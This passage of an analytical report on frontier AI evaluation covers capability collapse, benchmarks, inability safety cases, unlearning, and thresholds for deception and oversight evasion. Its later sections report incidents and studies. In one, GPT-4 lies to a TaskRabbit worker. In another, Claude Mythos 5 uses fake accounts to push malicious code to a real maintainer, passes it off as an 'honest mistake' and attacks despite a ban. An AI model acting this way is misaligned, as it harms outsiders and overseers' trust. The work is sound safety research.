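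Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Giving the models the solution method didn't help. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less before answering, although they had room to write more.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the experiments had confused reasoning with the ability to write out long answers. Some answers exceeded the models' output limits, and some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs of people. They kept their conclusion because the models had failed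 well within their output limits and on solvable puzzles that needed only 11 moves.

Another explanation is that small errors add up. Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time and is equally reliable on every move. Its error rate is then about 0.17% per move, and its success rate would fall to 66% with eight disks and 18% with ten. A steep decline therefore doesn't require any change in how the model reasons.

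But steady errors can't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. At that error rate, a model would make a mistake in its first 40 moves only about 6% of the time. In the experiments, the first mistake on the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The larger puzzles seem to have made even the early moves less reliable.

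Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rarer on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of moves, as we would expect from a model that relied heavily on stored examples.

Engineers can get round some of this by changing the software around the model. *LEAD* (2026) describes a setup where the model is given only the current position, makes one move and then starts afresh, so a long history can't interfere with the next move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that made over a million moves without a mistake to complete the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. An evaluator who had treated the collapse at eight disks as a fixed limit would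 have been wrong within months.

### Limits that expired

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to resist memorisation. The first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those Mitchell's group used, and every task is new. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems stayed below 20% on the first version for five years, until 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced the second version, which was harder to solve by brute force. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reported a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

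The third version of ARC-AGI consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when it launched in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

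The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the adapted score is a better guide to what an attacker might get from Astra, since an attacker could adapt the software too.

These results don't show how the models now solve the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers' training data can come to target even a carefully designed set of puzzles. A program can also do well by plain search. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote one that learned nothing and explored each game systematically, keeping track of where it had been. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an early preview, far more than the language models of the time. But whatever explains Astra's scores, arguments made in March that language models couldn't cope with unfamiliar games no longer worked by November.

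### From tests to real work

Even a test full of new questions may leave out part of the real job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Automatic tests checked whether code written by early-2025 AI agents worked. METR's reviewers also read one attempt at each task and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work.

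The agents often wrote working code that the project couldn't use as it stood, because it was insufficiently tested, badly formatted or poorly written. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice. The sample was small. The agents are also old now, so the gap between their scores and their usefulness may have changed.

For a hacking threshold, much of this gap doesn't matter. An attacker doesn't need code that other programmers can maintain, and an automatic check that an exploit works measures most of what the attacker wants. The check may still miss some things, such as whether the attack would escape notice.

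In biology, frontier models had outperformed experts on written tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, but Hong and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skill or whether a novice can get expert help from a model. They therefore ran a trial with 153 novices, in which people with language models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people with only the internet. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges assessed the results, so the finding is unlikely to be due to selective analysis.

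### When unreliability protects people

How reassuring brittleness should be depends on who is harmed by a failure. An attacker can usually discard a failed attempt and try again, and can often avoid a distribution shift by choosing familiar targets. Reciter succeeds against only 10.5% of targets if a tenth of them are familiar, but an attacker who first scans for well-known flaws can aim it at that tenth and succeed 60% of the time.

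An agent working unattended can't choose which problems it faces. A model trying to copy itself and survive without human help, for example, would have to recover if its server crashed. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time and any failure is final, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

That figure changes greatly if the agent can notice its mistakes and try again. With three independent tries per step and a perfect check on each result, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens one time in a million. The chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 99.99%. The table shows the results under weaker assumptions.

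| Conditions, with 99% success on a first try | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 37% |
| Three independent tries, perfect check | 99.99% |
| Three independent tries, but the check misses one wrong result in ten | 90% |
| Three tries, perfect check, but half of the failures are systematic | 61% |
| Three tries, perfect check, but all of the failures are systematic | 37% |

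A systematic failure is one that the model will repeat on every try, like BERT's wrong answers when the subject and object were swapped, so retrying does not fix it. Knowledge of mechanism would help an evaluator most with these failures, although the evaluator can also distinguish them from occasional errors by having the model attempt the same step repeatedly.

An attacker who uses software exploits can often install a copy of the target program, test each stage of an attack on it, and attack the real target only once everything works. Failures on the copy alert nobody, so even an unreliable model can be dangerous, provided that its failures aren't all systematic.

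Laboratory work offers fewer chances to check. Suppose a novice must complete ten steps, with a 70% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is under 3%. If the novice could check every step and try it up to three times, the chance would be 76%. But if a mistake shows only at the end, when nothing has grown, the novice has to repeat the whole procedure, and the chance of succeeding within three complete attempts is 8%. Each attempt also uses time and materials.

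A model that could identify which step of a failed experiment went wrong would move the novice from 8% towards 76% without improving anyone's manual skill. Evaluators of biological risk therefore have reason to test models on diagnosing real failures as well as on recalling the protocol.

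## Showing that a model lacks a capability

A model that can't work out why a laboratory culture died probably couldn't guide a novice through making a virus. This inference depends on several separate claims, which an inability argument has to state. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) compare the developer to someone explaining why a robber won't steal a diamond. The explanation might be that the robber is in jail or is honest. In an inability argument, the explanation is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. For an AI model, the claim of inability has to hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction.

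### From a harm to a test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an argument of this kind for hacking. In its example, a person without technical expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The table combines this template with the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

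| Step | Claim in the hacking example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | This is one of the easiest routes to serious harm | Evaluators miss an easier one, perhaps because governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Required abilities | The attacker must find a flaw and then exploit it | The attacker can buy or look up one of the two |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails certain capture-the-flag tasks would fail against real infrastructure | The tasks leave out something important, or the developer picks tasks that the model does badly |
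| Elicitation | Evaluators saw close to the model's best performance | An attacker has better software or private training data |
| Safety margin | Foreseeable improvements won't close the gap | A new technique brings a bigger improvement |
| Conclusion | The model can't give this person an apprentice's skill | The model changes after release, for instance by learning from its users |

The proxy tasks are usually easier than the real task. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, testing whether a model can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs. A model that can't do this is unlikely to support itself on the internet.

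This reasoning is weaker if different tasks are easy for people and for models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model 1% of the size of GPT-3 beats people at predicting the next word, while the best models of the time struggled with some tasks that a four-year-old could master. A model might therefore fail the "easy" test and still manage part of the dangerous task.

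Evaluators also need a pass mark. Goemans and colleagues would set it by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks without the model. They concede that volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers.

Nobody can list the scenarios for new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. That part of the case doesn't show that the model is incapable of such attacks, and it fails for a model with published weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. Even with a closed model, the harm might happen before the developer responds, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

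Goemans and colleagues assumed, without giving evidence, that they had identified everything relevant about the proxy tasks and every main reason a test might understate a model's ability. They also treated each claim as simply true or false, and suggested that later work assign probabilities. If the six steps in the table each had a 95% chance of holding, independently, the whole argument would have about a 74% chance of holding. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is bad, so the other 26% isn't the probability of a catastrophe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched a similar argument and said they did not claim that it would be sound, even for near-term systems.

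### What 300 failures can show

Suppose evaluators draw 300 hacking tasks at random from a large pool, and a model fails every one. If its true success rate across the pool is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The evaluators can therefore rule out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, n failures without a success give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures and a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

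A 1% limit on the success rate isn't very reassuring if someone can easily make many attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be below about 0.05%, and to show that it was, evaluators would need to see about 5,840 failures in a row.

The 300 trials also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluators used 30 tasks and let the model try each one ten times. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information, so the test effectively has only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5% rather than 1%.

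All these limits apply only to tasks like those in the pool. Suppose a fifth of real targets are of a kind the evaluators left out. The test doesn't rule out complete success against that fifth, so the upper limit on the model's overall success rate is about 21% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%). Testing another 3,000 tasks from the same pool would barely lower that limit. An attacker who could pick the targets might succeed much more often than that.

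Even within the pool, a test can easily miss rare successes. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a brake cable that never snaps in testing but does once enough cars are on the road. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 300 tasks about 97% of the time, but it would succeed about 100 times in a million attempts.

### Inability claims in 2026

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved. They reasoned that an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

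Anthropic no longer argues that its strongest models lack the capability described by the lower weapons threshold. It treats them as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and relies on safeguards to prevent that. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Inability claims now concern the next threshold up, and are already being made with less confidence. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". It kept the biological safeguards on the version for general use, so they no longer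 depended on whether the inability claim was right.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but found the evidence thin. Anthropic had relied heavily on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, and only three experts had assessed the help the model gave with chemical weapons. In one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours and the model had a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that this gave people 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They also objected that Anthropic hadn't asked anyone outside the company to check its claims about the threshold.

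*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes adding warning levels between the two weapons thresholds, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks an attacker faces. That would give companies something to measure when they can neither show that a model lacks the capability nor confirm that it has crossed the threshold.

After preliminary tests of a model called Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, though no one had yet shown that it had. OpenAI had placed earlier models at High. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. A policy that waited for positive proof would have left Astra under weaker safeguards until then.

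Companies still sometimes say confidently that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, meaning both that the model couldn't replace them and that it wasn't close to being able to. This claim was only about the model, so it was compatible with the company's later forecast, in November, that its research as a whole would cross the threshold.

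### The case for looking inside

As models approach a threshold, developers lose the wide margin that made inability arguments convincing. Some researchers conclude that evaluators should then study the computation itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. A safety case must cover inputs that nobody has tested.
2. Test results alone don't cover those inputs.
3. Knowledge of the model's computation could cover them.
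4. So a safety case needs knowledge of the computation.

Few people would dispute the requirement to cover untested inputs, since users will send a popular model far more requests than evaluators could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a November survey of interpretability research, supports the claim about test results. It lists verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because "behavioural tests can only confirm presence".

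One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but no number of failures rules out a success on the next try. Failures are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence the harder the evaluators tried to get a success. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability. If the testing is so thorough that a model with the ability would fail every test only 2% of the time, failing every test lowers the estimate to under 1%. If the testing is careless, and a model with the ability would fail every test 30% of the time, the estimate falls only to 11%.

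The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because knowledge of the computation isn't the only knowledge that could cover untested inputs. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They don't need an account of its circuits to say so, because it is too weak at much easier tasks. The argument is stronger when limited to models close to a threshold, since they have already passed the easier tests.

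Baeumel and colleagues gave a small example of such knowledge when they explained why GPT-NeoX-20B has trouble adding three numbers. Nobody has an explanation of that kind for why a frontier model couldn't design a pathogen.

### Absence is hard to prove inside a network too

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". That is the right standard for this use of interpretability, because a safety case would need such predictions. They also wrote that the field was still far from making satisfactory progress towards most of its goals.

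The survey by Barez and colleagues also acknowledges that an analysis may find one route by which a network produces a behaviour and miss the others. Most methods for tracing circuits explain how a model produces a single token, while a cyberattack might require thousands of tokens. Barez and colleagues regard both limits as open problems rather than permanent barriers.

When researchers claim that a model lacks a capability, the worst kind of error is to overlook a mechanism that provides it. Llama-3.1-8B still got some sums right without the 28 neurons that do most of its addition. Similarly, after a researcher disables the main circuit for a dangerous skill, other parts of the network may still contribute to it.

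Researchers may also miss a capability because they are looking for the wrong mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. People might do this by carrying, but the network used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only after the network was trained. Someone who had searched it for a carrying circuit would have found none and might have concluded that the network couldn't add.

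Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) how anyone searching a network could know they hadn't missed something, and whether they would have to understand 90% of it, 99%, or 99.99%. He was writing about hidden deception, but a hidden capability poses the same problem.

One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this problem by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations covered at best 20–50% of even the tiny pieces of networks they described. Capabilities pose a further difficulty because parts that each look harmless might combine into a dangerous skill.

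Nanda concluded that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to be highly reliable for AI systems far more capable than people, but that interpretability can still help because its errors differ from those of behavioural testing. If tests miss a capability 10% of the time and an internal examination misses it 30% of the time, both miss it only 3% of the time, provided their errors are independent. The errors wouldn't be independent if the evaluators had never thought of the dangerous task, because they would neither test for it nor look for it inside the model.

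### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The strongest argument for examining a model's internals comes from attempts to make models forget. Suppose two models both give useless answers about a dangerous virus. One never learned the facts, while the other learned them and its developer then trained it not to use them. An ordinary test may not distinguish the two, but someone who stole the second model might be able to recover the facts from it.

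Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after the developer has tried to remove the answer. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with no predictable difference in its weights.

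This definition concerns what is inside the network, but Deeb and Roger test it through behaviour. They chose facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and tried to remove them all from a trained model using several unlearning methods. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the retraining couldn't teach those 157 answers, any improvement beyond guessing had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

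The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. One method pushed the model away from the correct facts, one scrambled its internal activity on the topic, and one trained it on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, retraining brought its accuracy back to at least 88% of what the untouched model scored after the same retraining, which shows that the methods had left most of the knowledge in the model.

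That percentage isn't corrected for guessing. With four options per question, a model with none of the tested knowledge would score 25% by guessing. If the untouched model scored 80%, that 25% would count as 31% recovery. The 88% result is far above that level, so the conclusion stands, but a low recovery rate needn't mean that any knowledge survived.

Deeb and Roger did find low recovery rates for random birthdays, which they taught the model in a separate round of training and then tried to remove. The rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. They suspect that knowledge added late is shallower and easier to remove. If so, developers who test an unlearning method on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works.

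O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to make models that had never learned the knowledge. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training set. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

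The researchers tested what the models knew with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of this test, so it would have been a poor measure of what the models didn't know. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model doesn't see the options together.

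They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Even training on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid the suppression, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

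### Whether further training settles the matter

In both experiments, researchers distinguished suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge by comparing scores before and after training, without interpreting any circuits. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks the internal mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. On that view, how a model behaves under further training is evidence about its mechanisms.

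Behavioural testing has in one respect been better evidence than inspecting a model's internals. Deeb and Roger report that simple probes of a network's activity failed to find knowledge in models treated with the scrambling method, although attackers could still extract it with clever prompts. An evaluator who relied on the probes would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

However, as with other tests, recovering knowledge through further training shows that the model had it, but failing to recover it may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong training. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a method designed to resist retraining and recovered the knowledge only after an extensive search through training settings. They also accept that their test might fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network.

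The result is also limited by the amount of training, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to build the models. Anthropic's old 1% rule for elicitation would have allowed about 18 times as much text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the dataset and test they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

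Facts are also easier to test for than skills. Deeb and Roger's method needs items that reveal nothing about one another, and they say an ability such as coding is hard to divide into such items. If a model writes better attacks after training on some examples, the training may have taught it something new. The weapons and hacking thresholds mostly concern skills of this kind.

A developer that can document the training data of a filtered model has a reason, even before testing it, to believe that it is ignorant of what was removed. This evidence is separate from test scores and from findings about the model's circuits. But filters make mistakes, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn. Experiments on models of this size can't show how likely that is.

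A model that has never learned any dangerous biology might still be able to help someone use a document they already have. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones did. Suppression after training prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

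## Thresholds that mention deception, goals or awareness of testing

When an agent works unsupervised inside the company that built it, the harm it could do depends partly on what it tends to do without being asked, whereas someone who retrains a stolen model decides what to use it for. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a threshold for the danger from unsupervised agents, and all three thresholds use words that usually describe a mind, such as "subterfuge" and "awareness". These words could refer to conduct alone or to an inner state behind it.

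### Two readings of three thresholds

Anthropic's threshold covers heavily used systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", and so make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Its definition includes the phrase "goal-directed operation and subterfuge", which can be read as describing behaviour or mental states. On a behavioural reading, a goal-directed model keeps working towards a result and finds another route when the first fails, and subterfuge is action that gives people a false picture of what the model is doing. On a mental reading, the model must also represent the result, act for its sake and intend to mislead.

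The words "deliberately or inadvertently" favour the behavioural reading. They cover aims that a person gives the model as well as aims it acquires by accident in training, so a developer can't argue that its model is below the threshold because the model has no aims of its own. Under the mental reading, a developer could make that argument, and no accepted test could settle it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness below its Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches this level if its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness here is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get past basic oversight. Both definitions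 are behavioural, but "instrumental reasoning", or choosing steps as means to an end, refers to a process.

That makes this level the closest of the three to a mechanism threshold. On a strict reading, a model that evaded oversight by repeating something from its training data would stay below the level, even if people lost just as much control over it. The words "cannot rule out" limit this problem, because a developer that was unsure how its model had evaded oversight would have to treat the level as reached.

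OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. A Tier 1 model shows basic situational awareness when evaluators elicit it, and deceives people only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". The higher tiers require a growing ability to avoid detection, until monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. On a behavioural reading, a model is aware of a test if it can correctly identify one or acts differently during one, whereas a mental reading requires it to understand that it is being tested. Only the behavioural reading clearly covers a model that behaves better in tests but never mentions them.

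### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

GPT-4's exchange with a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 shows how the readings differ. In OpenAI's account, the worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The evaluators had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

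Melanie Mitchell challenged the claim that GPT-4 had acted autonomously by pointing to the help it needed. She also doubted the claim that it had deceived anyone because, in Rushing's summary, it is unclear whether GPT-4 can form the beliefs that lying requires.

A behavioural reading can account for the objection about autonomy, because evaluators can record how much help they gave the model. OpenAI's Tier 1 describes a case much like the GPT-4 episode. The episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 reached Google's level, which requires a model to discover relevant details of its situation. GPT-4 was also far from meeting Anthropic's threshold, because it did not have the extensive access to sensitive assets that the threshold requires.

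The objection about belief matters only on the mental reading. GPT-4's written reasoning looks like a plan to lie, but it may not be an accurate record. One conversation can't show why GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment. Evaluators could learn more by varying the conversation, using Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is trying to do something. Suppose the worker had said they were happy to help robots. If GPT-4 told that worker the truth and lied only when the truth might put the worker off helping, the best explanation would be that it lied to get help. If it claimed a vision impairment either way, it might have been repeating a common excuse.

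### The case against calling it scheming

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to call any of this scheming. They argue that a language model has no continuing self that could hold a secret plan. In their view, it reproduces patterns from its training text, which includes a great deal of human deceit, and whatever went wrong in one conversation does not carry over to the next. They think talk of intentions makes an engineering fault look like a character flaw and distracts people from the training that caused it.

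Supporters of a functional definition can accept most of this. They can say that a model deceives someone if it gives them a false belief and the best explanation of its output is that the false belief helps the model complete its task. This definition doesn't mention a self. It is enough for many safety purposes, because a maintainer who approves malicious code after a false message has the same problem whether or not the sender had beliefs.

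The point about new conversations is also weaker for agents, which often carry notes from one stretch of work to the next. Even without memory, a bad tendency can recur because every copy of a model starts with the same weights. But the sceptics may be right that no plan lasts beyond a single task, in which case there is less reason to fear that many copies will work patiently towards a shared secret aim. A functional definition can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on what causes the conduct.

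### Why the cause matters more for propensity

A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, and an attacker can use that ability regardless of what produced it. A claim about propensity, however, is a prediction of what the model will do when nobody has told it to cause harm, and that prediction depends on why the model misbehaved before.

Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's files in 20 of 1,000 test runs. All 20 deletions occur among the 40 runs in which the instructions were ambiguous and a permission error blocked the work. If the ambiguity was the cause, clearer instructions should end the deletions. If the agent removes whatever blocks its work, clearer instructions won't help. In that case, if such errors block 300 of every 1,000 real tasks, the developer can expect about 150 deletions per 1,000 tasks. The evaluator could distinguish the two causes without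 examining the network's internals, by running some tests with only ambiguous instructions and others with only a permission error.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues separately about ability and propensity. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports the last claim with evidence from how it trained the models as well as from tests. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

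### The attack on a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to work out the cause of a real attack that happened in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise.

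Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

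Bad instructions may have caused some of the misconduct. XenoSpectrum reports that some exercises mistakenly banned use of the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this error. In the attack on the maintainer, the model described real people as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI wasn't yet sure in August "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

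### What the replays varied

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary, then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while software without internet access simulated realistic responses to its commands.

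They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added information to all 16 pieces. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With an average of about four additions, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

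The table compares these results with what three explanations would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Summary shows that the maintainer is real | Summary also forbids the attack |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake about the target | Stops | Stops |
| Pursuit of the task, with reasoning biased to permit it | Often continues | May stop or continue |
| A stable aim to do harm | Continues | Continues, unless it expects someone to catch it |
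| Result for Mythos 5 | Continued in 25 of 25 runs | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

An honest mistake can't easily explain the first result. The second result is some evidence against a stable aim to do harm, since one explicit instruction usually stopped the attack. But a model with such an aim might also obey when it suspected that someone was watching. The rate after the ban was three in 25, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. Developers would also normally put such a ban in the user or system prompt, where a model might follow it more reliably.

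Järviniemi and colleagues favour the biased-reasoning explanation. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the exercise's designers had planted the project because it contained a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers keep such a file. In 34% of responses, the model argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended one. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial.

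All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They suspect training favoured models whose conclusions let them complete their work, but they had little information about the training and describe this evidence as relatively indirect.

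Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's separate investigation of similar incidents also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated. In April, Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's system card, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the bad conduct came from solving users' tasks by unwanted means and not from hidden goals.

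This cause is a problem for a threshold that requires an intention to deceive. A developer could argue that Mythos 5 did not intend to deceive a real person, because it had concluded that the maintainer was simulated. The more a model's reasoning excused its conduct, the easier it would be to argue that the model had not crossed the threshold. On the behavioural reading, false messages from fake accounts count as deception whatever the model had concluded about the recipient.

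### Models that don't attack, for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises to see whether they would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

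Of the two models that never attacked, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote in its reasoning that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers. If those were their real reasons, GPT-5.5 should attack more once the barriers are gone, and Opus 5.5 shouldn't. The replays of the July incident, which began with an attack already under way, fit that prediction. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, even in conditions where it said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 didn't attack in any of the replays.

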